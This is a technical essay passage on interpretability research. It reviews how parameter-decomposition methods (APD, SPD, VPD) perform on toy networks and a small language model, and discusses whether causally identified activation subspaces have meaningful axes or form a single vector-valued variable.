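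Even a correct decomposition may not give a causal subspace a single set of axes. In each layer of the language model that VPD examines, three attention matrices and one feed-forward matrix read from the residual stream, so a subspace of the stream could have four sets of reading directions in every later layer. The losses don't require these sets to agree, and each can contain more directions than the subspace has dimensions. If many matrices read along the same few directions, that would be better evidence for those axes than one matrix could provide.

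VPD relies heavily on a preference for short descriptions, but its proponents doubt that they are measuring the right length. They want a short account of the computation, including the nonlinear steps, whereas VPD minimises the number and complexity of the weights the network uses on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues call this a proxy. They see no reason to think that the rank-one constraint and the frequency penalty are the best choices, and they say that there is still no principled, general measure of a subcomponent's simplicity.

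Rank also depends on how the architecture divides a computation into layers. Braun and colleagues point out that APD may assign a higher total rank to a network that spreads a computation over several layers than to one that performs essentially the same computation in a single layer. They would prefer a measure that gives both networks the same value. They suggest that singular learning theory might provide one, using a quantity that measures how freely the weights can change without affecting performance.

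## What weight decompositions have found

### Toy networks with known mechanisms

The first tests used networks small enough for researchers to work out the mechanisms themselves. One of them, the toy model of superposition, squeezes many inputs through a few dimensions and then tries to restore them:

$$\hat x = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b).$$

In the smallest version, *x* has five features and *W* maps them into a plane, so each column of *W* is the direction of one feature. Few features are active at once, and a column affects the output only when its feature is active. Braun and colleagues therefore took the columns as the true mechanisms. Each mechanism is a rank-one matrix that maps one input coordinate to one direction in the plane. A singular value decomposition can't find all five, because *W* has rank two.

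For each column, they found the best-matching component and measured the cosine similarity and the ratio of lengths between the two. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the test with SPD.

| Network | Method | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
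| 40 features in 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

APD and SPD both found the right directions, although APD's components were too short. APD was also brittle on the five-feature network and needed a special adjustment there. SPD needed less tuning and gave the same result with different seeds.

A weight decomposition can find five definite directions in a plane, but activation statistics could in principle find them too. If the features are active independently, the theorem on overcomplete ICA guarantees that the distribution of activations determines all five directions.

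In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025), Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey point out another limitation, which is that the features in this network are in superposition but the mechanisms aren't, because each weight belongs to only one mechanism. They built a harder network whose mechanisms share weights because it has to output random linear combinations of the features.

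Bushnaq and colleagues made a different change, inserting an identity matrix between *W* and *W*ᵀ. APD failed on this network. SPD recovered the five columns of *W* and split the identity matrix into two subcomponents, both of which almost every input needs. A feature doesn't need a subcomponent whose reading direction is perpendicular to its own, but a direction in the plane can be perpendicular to at most one of the five feature directions. If these form a regular pentagon and the features are equally common, ten pairs of reading directions tie for leaving the subcomponents unused most often. The matrix that writes to the plane therefore picks out five directions, but the identity matrix that reads from it doesn't pick out a unique pair of axes.

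Another toy network has to compute 100 functions, *y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + ReLU(*x*ᵢ), with only 50 neurons. APD and SPD both split the matrix leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one for each function. APD also split the matrix leading out of the neurons into about 100 components, while SPD found the single block of 50 subcomponents described earlier.

Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and that Braun and colleagues ran APD with the wrong number of active components. But SPD's result depends on tuning too. If the penalty on importance is too strong, SPD splits the output matrix into about 100 parts as well, and if it is too weak, one input activates many parts of the input matrix. The strong penalty also makes reconstruction worse, which is a good reason to reject that split. But Bushnaq's team didn't know in advance whether to expect one block or 100 parts, so this is a weaker test than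 recovering the columns of *W*.

It is also unclear what kind of computation this network performs. Braun and colleagues suspected that its solution depends less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should. If *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2026) is right, success on this network is weaker evidence that the methods can separate mechanisms in superposition.

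SPD also recovered functions whose neurons are spread over two or three layers, whereas APD struggled with more than two layers. The SPD results for these deeper networks varied with the random seed, and Bushnaq and colleagues think unlucky starting weights may be the cause.

### A language model with 67 million parameters

To test VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer language model on the Pile, a large text dataset. They decomposed its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices into 38,912 rank-one subcomponents. About 10,000 of these were in use after training, and an average of 205 had importance above zero at each token position.

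This is a small model by current standards. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, puts the largest demonstrations of parameter decomposition at about 100 million parameters, one to three orders of magnitude smaller than the Gemma 2 models with public collections of SAEs. It describes the scalability and interpretation of these methods as still under evaluation. Braun, Bushnaq and Sharkey worked on APD, SPD and VPD, so much of the evidence also comes from one group.

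The decomposed model predicts text almost as well as the original when it keeps every subcomponent, but does worse when it keeps only those that VPD marks as important.

| What the model uses | Validation loss | Equivalent share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Subcomponents with random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
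| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The last column gives the point in the original training run at which the model had the same loss. An increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 makes the model no better than it was after about 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the equivalent figure was 10% when one layer of GPT-4 was replaced with an SAE's reconstruction, although comparing such different models is difficult.

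### What the adversary can break

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether the subcomponents rated unimportant can be removed in any combination by running an adversarial search for the most damaging masks that the importance values allow. They measured damage by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and masked models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

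| Adversarial steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

With random masks, the divergence was about 0.24. In the usual form of this measure, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would score at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked model is therefore much worse than one that ignores the text.

By VPD's own definition, the subcomponents do not fully account for the model's mechanisms, because some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents matter a great deal.

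Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness would be undesirable, because an unrestricted adversary can exploit the noise from inactive mechanisms. This is a good argument against demanding perfect robustness, but it doesn't fully explain the result. The adversary had to use the same settings for all 128 sequences in a batch, so it couldn't choose them to suit a single input. Damage across the whole batch suggests a more systematic error. Bushnaq and colleagues say the decomposition is less robust than they would like and suspect that much better results are possible.

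It is also unclear whether the decomposition is robust enough to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model. The results support only the claim that the importance values are roughly right for typical removals but can fail badly for unusual combinations. Adversarial training did help, because without it the adversary could make the reconstruction worse than random.

### Comparison with transcoders

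A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts the output of a feed-forward block from the block's input instead of reconstructing the input. A cross-layer transcoder can also write to later layers. Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four feed-forward blocks with either VPD subcomponents or transcoders and measured the increase in loss. For a given number of active parts, VPD increased the loss less than transcoders did, under three ways of counting those parts.

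However, VPD learns to reproduce the model's final output, whereas standard transcoders learn to reproduce each block's output. When the team trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD's general advantage disappeared. The results then depended on whether the transcoders were trained on the original activations ("clean" inputs) or on activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders ("modified" inputs).

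| Method | Increase in loss, same inputs as in training | Increase in loss, other type of input |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders, modified inputs | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

The large increases in the last column show that transcoders trained on modified inputs had learned to compensate for one another's errors. VPD can't do this as easily because its parts must add up to the original weights. Its training also masks different sets of matrices at random, which resembles the test conditions. The comparison is good evidence that VPD is less sensitive to such changes, though transcoders trained for a particular setting can reconstruct the output better.

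The team also tested whether the parts respond to coherent kinds of text. They showed a language model several passages that activate a part and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. When the team ignored importances below 0.1, the model did about as well for VPD subcomponents as for standard transcoder features.

Some VPD runs produced subcomponents that seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the coordinate was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. A single axis may therefore contain two features, so we may learn little about its negative direction from a name for its positive one.

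### Attention to the previous token

An attention head compares the current token's query vector with the key vectors of that token and earlier ones, and attends most to the tokens whose keys match best. The model has six heads in each layer. In the second layer, one puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and several others also attend strongly to recent tokens.

We can write the attention score as a sum over pairs of subcomponents, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. If their reading directions are *v*_Q and *v*_K and their writing directions are *u*_Q and *u*_K, the pair adds

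$$(v_Q^\top h_t)\,(u_Q^\top R_\tau u_K)\,(v_K^\top h_s)$$

to the score that token *t* gives token *s*. The matrix *R*_τ is a rotation that depends on the distance τ between the tokens. Each head has its own section of *u*_Q and *u*_K, but all the heads share the same two reading directions.

One pair of query and key subcomponents seems to account for most of the attention to recent tokens. The query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%. The middle factor is largest at short distances in several heads, including the one that attends most to the previous token. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that normally attended to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had no noticeable effect on this pattern.

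This intervention on a single axis has a clear effect and shows how a mechanism can be spread over several heads. The heads mostly seem to read different information from the recent tokens, though Bushnaq and colleagues call the evidence for this weak.

The result doesn't completely determine the query subcomponent's reading direction. Suppose one part of a matrix is always important, and another is important only on some inputs. For any number *a*,

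$$u_1v_1^\top + u_2v_2^\top = u_1(v_1 + a\,v_2)^\top + (u_2 - a\,u_1)v_2^\top.$$

This changes the reading direction of the first part and the writing direction of the second. If the second part is unimportant only when its coordinate *v*₂ᵀ*h* is zero, both descriptions need the same parts on every input. VPD's penalties for importance and frequency then don't favor any value of *a*.

The masks can remove this freedom if the second part sometimes has a large coordinate but no effect. For example, another query subcomponent in the same layer has a large coordinate on most uses of "is", "seems" and similar verbs, but it is usually important only after words like "it" or "there". In "she is", we can remove it safely. If we changed the two parts as above, removing the second would leave an extra *a*(*v*₂ᵀ*h*)*u*₁, which could change the attention to recent tokens. This could make VPD favor the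 original directions.

### Repeating the decomposition with new seeds

Bushnaq and colleagues also decomposed the same language model with five different seeds. For each direction in one run, they found the highest cosine similarity with any direction in another run, then averaged these values.

| What they compared | After training | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing directions | 0.48 | 0.13 |
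| Reading directions | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole subcomponents, *uv*ᵀ | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Groups of subcomponents | 0.32 | Not reported |

The runs agree much more than they would by chance, but most of the directions are not close matches. A cosine similarity of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and the reported similarities are averages of the best matches.

The cosine similarity between whole subcomponents is the most useful figure, because it is high only when the reading and writing directions match as a pair. For two rank-one matrices, it equals the cosine between their reading directions multiplied by the cosine between their writing directions. Reversing both directions of a subcomponent leaves its matrix unchanged, so the arbitrary choice of sign doesn't affect the figure.

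An average of 0.28 could mean that a little over a quarter of the subcomponents return exactly and the rest have almost no counterpart, or that every subcomponent returns with both of its directions about 58 degrees off. The average alone doesn't show which is true, though the first would be much better for someone trying to identify individual axes.

If different runs find the same higher-rank mechanisms but split them along different axes, then grouping the subcomponents should produce groups that match almost perfectly across runs. Their similarity was only 0.32, which suggests that these different splits aren't the main reason the runs disagree. However, the grouping method was only loosely tuned, so the groups may have had different boundaries in different runs.

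Transcoders trained on the final output were slightly less consistent than VPD's separate directions, averaging 0.44 for the per-layer version and 0.35 for the cross-layer version. Standard transcoders were more consistent, at 0.81 and 0.61. They have to reproduce everything a block writes, including variation that doesn't affect the output, so their greater consistency could come from the statistics of the activations rather than a closer match to the model's mechanisms.

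Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much to rely on these figures. They suggest that a network might have a space of equally faithful decompositions rather than a single correct one. The directions found in any one run would then be one choice among several, and only what all the good decompositions share would be a fact about the network.

But the adversarial results suggest that training may also have stopped before reaching a better and more consistent solution. Researchers could investigate this by checking whether decompositions that resist the adversary better also agree more with one another.

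The number of subcomponents in use is much more stable than their directions. The team varied the number available to VPD from half to four times the original, and each time between 6,500 and 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. The transcoders used nearly all the features they had. This is good evidence that VPD avoids feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones.

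A second test of splitting is less convincing. The team measured the share of parts in a small decomposition that had more than one match in a larger one, counting a cosine similarity above 0.5 as a match. The share was 57.0% for per-layer transcoders and 2.7% for VPD. But VPD's writing directions had an average best match of only 0.48 even between runs of the same size. Many subcomponents may therefore have had no match, which would also keep the share low.

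### The missing test on a causal subspace

None of these experiments starts with a subspace found by an interchange intervention, so they don't show whether the reading and writing directions of subcomponents would be useful axes inside such a subspace. In the closest experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues edited the writing direction of one subcomponent to alter the model's choice of emoticons. This supports treating that subcomponent as a unit, but they picked an easy case, and ordinary fine-tuning did better.

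The comparison would be practical to make in the language model. Its second layer uses only 15 subcomponents in the query matrix, 48 in the key matrix and 226 in the value matrix. After finding a causal subspace in the activations that this layer reads, a researcher could project the subcomponents' reading directions onto it and check whether they cluster around a few lines. They could then swap the activation along each line separately and compare the effects with those of swaps along randomly chosen axes. Repeating this with decompositions from other seeds would show whether the same lines recur even when the individual subcomponents differ.

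## Treating the subspace as one vector-valued variable

A causally identified subspace might carry a single variable whose value is a whole vector, as wind velocity is. Weather stations often record wind as an eastward and a northward component, but any two perpendicular directions would describe it equally well, so no pair is the true one. The subspace may likewise have no true axes, in which case searching for them is a mistake.

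### Causal models with vector values

A causal model consists of variables, a set of possible values for each, and rules that compute some variables from others. The definition in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* doesn't restrict what the values are, so they can be truth values, numbers or vectors. A model of weekday arithmetic could have one variable whose values are seven points on a circle. It would add two days by rotating the point by two sevenths of a full turn, without needing separate variables for the point's coordinates.

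Causal abstraction can also match one high-level variable with a group of low-level ones. The same paper builds a small network by hand for the task of comparing two pairs of objects. If the objects are coded as 0 or 1, two hidden units process the left pair:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ x_2 - x_1).$$

The two units are both 0 when the objects match, and (1, 0) or (0, 1) when they differ. The high-level variable "the left pair matches" corresponds to both units together and is true when they are equal.

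Suppose the base input gives (1, 0) and the source gives (0, 1). Replacing both of the base's units with the source's still encodes a mismatch, as the causal model predicts. Replacing only the first gives (0, 0), the code for a match, although the objects don't match in either input. Replacing only the second gives (1, 1), which no input produces. So a component of the code doesn't necessarily represent a separate part of the variable.

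However, the next layer gives both units the same weights, so it depends only on their sum. The plane therefore has a special direction, (1, 1), even though the causal model treats the pair as one variable. Causal abstraction allows a researcher to treat a group of units as one variable, but it doesn't show that the group has no further structure.

There are three main views about what else could be true of the axes. On the no-axes view, there is no fact about them. On the fixed-axes view, the network's mechanisms or the causes of its data determine them. On the purpose-relative view, they depend on a task, a set of outputs or something we want to explain.

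### The no-axes view

The best argument for treating the subspace as one vector-valued variable is that anything we can say in one set of coordinates can also be said in another. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes gives the example of replacing a person's height and weight with height + weight and height − weight. He leaves open whether the sum and difference are odd properties or just an odd way to talk about height and weight.

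Translation also covers single-axis interventions. Changing one coordinate always gives the vector a new value, so someone who knows the effect of every possible vector already knows the effect of every single-axis change, without having to name any axes.

Joshi and colleagues come close to this view. They count any subspace as a feature, and they describe identifiability as a statement about what structure the evidence can recover, not about what entities exist. But what the evidence can recover depends on the experiment. In another of their examples, two iron filings, one of them magnetised, seem identical when we look at them or weigh them, but a magnet reveals the difference. Swapping a whole subspace could likewise miss a difference that another experiment would reveal.

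The argument from translation also has a gap, because the function from vectors to effects may be simpler on some axes than on others. In the network with outputs max(0, *z*₁) and max(0, *z*₂), for example, the diagonal coordinates interact but the original ones don't, and this is true of the network whatever coordinates we use to describe it. The no-axes view is therefore more plausible as a claim about subspaces where the function is equally simple on all axes than as a claim about all subspaces.

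### The fixed-axes view

Researchers who decompose weights usually look for axes in the network's mechanisms, while those who use ICA or causal representation learning look for them in the independent causes of the data. Both can point out that poorly chosen variables make a simple system look complicated.

Spirtes shows this with two particles on a line. Their positions *P*₁ and *P*₂ are independent, and neither affects the other. We can describe the same particles by

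$$C = 2P_1 + P_2, \qquad D = P_1 + 2P_2.$$

If the positions are 2 and 3, then *C* is 7 and *D* is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes *C* to 3 and *D* to 6, so intervening on one position changes both new variables. Changing *C* to 4 while *D* stays at 8 moves both particles, to 0 and 4. Whether an intervention changes one variable or two therefore depends on which variables we use to describe the particles.

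Describing the system with *C* and *D* has a disadvantage. If the positions have equal variance, *C* and *D* have a correlation of 0.8, even though neither causes the other and they have no common cause. (*C* and *D* describe the same facts as the positions, so the positions don't cause them.) In another of Spirtes's examples, *A* causes *B*, and the same mixing produces two variables that each depend on the other, a loop that the original description doesn't have.

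We could therefore prefer variables that are independent unless something causally connects them. Spirtes points out that infinitely many sets of variables satisfy this rule in a linear Gaussian system, for much the same reason that ICA can't find axes in a round Gaussian cloud. He says one suitable set always exists in a linear non-Gaussian system. So if we choose variables to satisfy the rule, the fact that they satisfy it is no evidence that they are the real ones.

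The particles also occupy different places, so it is natural to treat their positions as the real variables. We can push one particle without touching the other, but changing only *C* requires coordinated pushes in two places. Spirtes doubts that this argument applies widely, since properties such as inflation and gross domestic product don't occupy separate regions. The argument doesn't help us choose variables in the residual stream either, because a researcher can change any direction there equally easily.

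The axes that fit the network's mechanisms can also differ from those that fit the data. For example, ICA can find diagonal sources even when the network processes *z*₁ and *z*₂ separately. Anyone who believes in fixed axes has to say which kind they mean, and the choice probably depends on whether they want to explain the network's computation or its training data.

### The purpose-relative view

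A pilot preparing to land divides the wind into headwind and crosswind. These axes depend on the runway's direction, so the same wind is divided differently for a runway pointing another way. The axes still aren't arbitrary, because they help predict how the landing will go.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* defends a similar view of algorithms. One circuit in the paper computes whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the results. A second circuit computes whether the left pair matches and gets the final answer directly from all four objects. Each circuit's values can be calculated from the other's, because the right pair matches exactly when the second circuit's two values agree. But to imitate a change to only the first circuit's left-pair variable, we would have to override the second circuit's left-pair value and also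 rewrite the rule for its final answer.

The paper accepts that the second circuit implements the first algorithm in a minimal sense, since the translation gives us complete control, but denies that every such translation explains the system well. People usually want to predict what a system will do on new inputs, after further training or on a task they have only partly specified. The algorithm's variables are more likely to support these predictions if they are native to how the system works. The paper concludes that the right restrictions on translations may differ between systems and tasks.

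Other work also makes causal variables relative to a purpose. Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, recommends asking whether to use a variable as a cause in a particular type of study, rather than whether it is a cause in general. According to *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022), the philosopher James Woodward originally defined causation relative to a chosen set of variables, then dropped this condition from his most general notion of cause. As its title suggests, the paper favours the relative version. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* defines an interpretation relative to a level of abstraction, because trying to do without one led to pathological definitions of when two algorithms are the same.

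One objection is that purposes may permit too many choices of variables. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, Franklin-Hall (2014) argues that Woodward's account can't explain why high-level explanations are sometimes best, because it lacks effective constraints on the choice of variables. The same worry applies to axes, since recombining linear outputs can make any basis look separable.

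The pilot example suggests a partial reply. The pilot chooses the runway, but the wind and the runway then determine the crosswind. Similarly, once a researcher has chosen the task and its outputs, whether a given axis separates those outputs is a fact about the network. The researcher has to make that choice before looking for axes, or the result means little. If the same axes work for many unrelated purposes, the purpose-relative view adds little to the fixed-axes view.

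### A city's country and language

Suppose that a subspace carries both a city's country and its main language, and that a researcher can set them separately. This case is hypothetical, since no method in the RAVEL benchmark managed to separate these two attributes. But they do vary independently in the world. Canada and Cameroon both have English-speaking and French-speaking cities:

| | English | French |
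|---|---|---|
| Canada | Toronto | Montreal |
| Cameroon | Bamenda | Douala |

Take Toronto as the base and Douala as the source. If the subspace consists of a country part and a language part, we can predict the model's answers after four different swaps.

| Part taken from Douala | Country answer | Language answer |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Canada | English |
| Both | Cameroon | French |
| Country only | Cameroon | English |
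| Language only | Canada | French |

If the subspace were a single variable with no components, only the first two rows would describe changes to it. If the network also behaves as the last two rows predict, the no-axes view is incomplete. The researcher has found two variables and can predict the effects of combinations they haven't tried.

However, this only establishes that the subspace splits into two blocks. The country block may have many dimensions, since it has to distinguish many countries, and the experiment doesn't show which axes, if any, it has. The no-axes view could therefore still hold within each block, even if it fails for the whole subspace.

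The two variables may be causally dependent, but if the model computes a city's language partly from its country, "the country direction" is ambiguous. Under Dong's distinction between total and direct effects, we let the language respond to the country for a total effect and hold it fixed for a direct effect. These could require different directions, and the choice depends on what the researcher wants to know.

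### A day of the week

The no-axes view fits weekdays better because some language models represent them on a ring, where swapping a single coordinate doesn't change any recognisable attribute of the weekday.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* lists three conditions for part of a system to represent a property. The part must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the part must be able to misrepresent the property. A coordinate on the weekday ring could meet all three for the property "the cosine of the day's angle". But a coordinate on any rotated axis could meet them just as well for a cosine measured from a different starting angle, so the conditions don't determine a unique axis.

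The weekday is also hard to split into two variables because seven is prime, so two variables with at least two values each can't have exactly seven combinations. We could divide the days into weekend and working days and number the days in each group, but some combinations, such as the fourth day of the weekend, would be unused. Adding a day would also change the two variables in a complicated way.

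Months are different, because twelve is three times four. If we number them from 0 to 11, the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 determine the month. Adding months changes each remainder separately, so a network could store the month as two variables, one with three values and one with four. The rings in language models instead put all twelve months on one circle. Whether the month is one variable or two therefore depends on the network, not on the meaning of "month".

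The conclusion about the weekday could still change if all the neurons that take input from the plane turned out to use the same two directions and process them separately.

### Structure without axes

A vector-valued variable can have a lot of structure without having preferred axes. Wind, for example, has a speed, and the directions of two winds differ by a definite angle, whether or not we choose an x-axis. We can see this by asking which changes of coordinates preserve each kind of structure.

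| Structure | Changes that preserve it | Example of a fact it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Sums and differences | Any invertible linear map | Douala differs from Montreal as Bamenda differs from Toronto |
| Distances | Rotations and reflections | Monday is closer to Tuesday than to Thursday |
| Angles measured in one direction around a circle | Rotations | Thursday is three steps after Monday |
| A split into blocks | A separate invertible map inside each block | The country can change while the language stays the same |
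| Axes | Reordering, reversing and rescaling coordinates | This coordinate is a variable by itself |

The fact about the four cities requires no axes because

$$h_{\text{Douala}} = h_{\text{Montreal}} + h_{\text{Bamenda}} - h_{\text{Toronto}}$$

is either true in every basis or false in every basis.

Even a useful metric, or measure of distance, doesn't determine axes. Suppose that we measure a small step δ in the subspace by how much it changes the outputs. If *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the coordinates, the average squared change is approximately

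$$\delta^\top G\,\delta, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[J^\top J].$$

If every direction has some effect, we can choose coordinates in which *G* is the identity matrix. Rotating those coordinates leaves *G* unchanged, so *G* alone doesn't determine a preferred set of axes.

Adding a second metric usually does. Let Σ be the covariance of the activations in the subspace, which tells us how far they typically vary in each direction. The directions that solve

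$$Gv = \lambda\,\Sigma^{-1}v$$

are unique up to order, sign and scale if the values of λ are all different. They show where ordinary variation has the largest and smallest effects on the outputs. Someone who wants to compress the activations might find these axes useful, but they don't have to carry separate variables. The long and short axes of an ellipse are also definite, yet an ellipse isn't made of two parts. For an ideal ring of weekdays that the network treats alike, both metrics are the same in every direction, and no axes stand out.

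### What a single variable can hide

The no-axes view becomes too easy to defend if any successful swap counts as evidence for a single variable. Overwriting a layer's activations at every token position always reproduces the source run's output, so every layer would count as one variable. The resulting causal model would be correct but explain almost nothing.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem for early accounts of what it means for a physical system to perform a computation, arguing that these accounts made computation trivial. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, their arguments assumed that each state of the computation was a single undivided whole. David Chalmers responded by representing a state as a vector and requiring a separate part of the physical system to realise each component. This requirement was meant to keep the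 account from being trivial. The later proof that sufficiently flexible maps can match almost any algorithm shows that the requirement isn't enough by itself, but removing it makes the problem worse.

The size of the subspace matters for the same reason. A researcher who chooses a larger *k* than necessary may include a second variable without noticing, because the original task never tests it. Spirtes and Scheines illustrate this danger in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations* with an invented example about total cholesterol, which includes both HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which causes it.

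| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Probability of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 |

The average risk in their population is about 0.48, so setting total cholesterol to medium could greatly lower or greatly raise the risk, depending on how a drug or diet does it. A randomised trial of one drug would produce a single estimate and would not show that another drug could have the opposite effect.

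In a second version of the example, both ways of reaching a medium total give a 0.3 probability of heart disease. The effect on heart disease is then well defined, and total cholesterol alone is enough to predict it. But HDL also affects another disease, whose probability is 0.2 when HDL is low and 0.9 when it is high, so the effect of total cholesterol on that disease is still ambiguous.

Setting all *k* coordinates determines everything inside the subspace, so a whole activation vector isn't ambiguous in this way. The ambiguity appears when a researcher gives several vectors the same label. Suppose Montreal and Douala are both labeled "French-speaking". Swapping the subspace from either city into a prompt about Toronto should change the language answer to French, but only the swap from Douala should change the country answer to Cameroon. An experiment that measures only the language answer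 would give a perfect score and miss the country variable.

Treating a subspace as one variable can hide a real division. It would have done so with BERT's apparent entailment subspace, which turned out to store two word identities. But Dong points out that coarse variables can be easier to measure, simplify causal models and reveal patterns that hold across many cases. Someone who only wants to change the language answer may not need a finer description.

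### When to split a subspace

The examples suggest a test for whether a *k*-dimensional subspace contains two variables.

1. Choose the outputs before looking for a split. For the cities, these would be the answers to questions about country and language.
2. Propose two smaller subspaces that together span the original one. It isn't enough to propose one of them, because changing one part while holding the other fixed has no definite meaning until we specify both.
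3. On held-out inputs, take one part from the base and the other from the source. Check whether the outputs match the predictions of a causal model with two variables.
4. Check that each part makes a difference of its own. If one part has no effect on any chosen output, the researcher may just have included unnecessary dimensions.
5. Repeat the swaps with random splits into subspaces of the same sizes. The proposed split should do much better.

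Spirtes gives a simple example of the problem in step 2. Let *A* and *B* each be 0 or 1, and let *C* be 1 when they differ and 0 otherwise. To change *C*, we have to change *B* if we hold *A* fixed, or *A* if we hold *B* fixed, so "changing only *C*" could mean either.

Recombining parts can create vectors unlike any the network normally produces, so a failure in step 3 doesn't prove that the variables are inseparable. A real input with the same combination of values, if one exists, can help explain the failure. For example, if we replace the language part of Toronto's vector with Douala's, the model should answer both questions as it does for Montreal. If it gives strange answers instead, comparing the artificial vector with Montreal's could show whether the split is wrong or the vector is just unusual.

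The effect of a swap may also vary for reasons other than hidden parts. Dong distinguishes a variable that combines several causes, such as total cholesterol, from one whose effect depends on the context, like a headache drug that affects patients differently. Splitting the variable solves only the first problem. To tell the two apart, a researcher can keep the base prompt fixed and compare source vectors with the same label. If these vectors still have different effects, the subspace contains a difference that the label doesn't capture. If the effects differ only when the prompt changes, the context may be responsible.

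If a subspace passes the test, the researcher should split it and can repeat the test on each part. If they reach one-dimensional parts, they have found axes for the chosen outputs. If every reasonable split of a larger part fails, they can treat that part as a vector-valued variable for now. This conclusion is weaker than a successful split, which proves that separable parts exist, because the search may have missed the right split. The case for a single variable is stronger when a symmetry also explains why no axes should stand out, as with an ideal ring.
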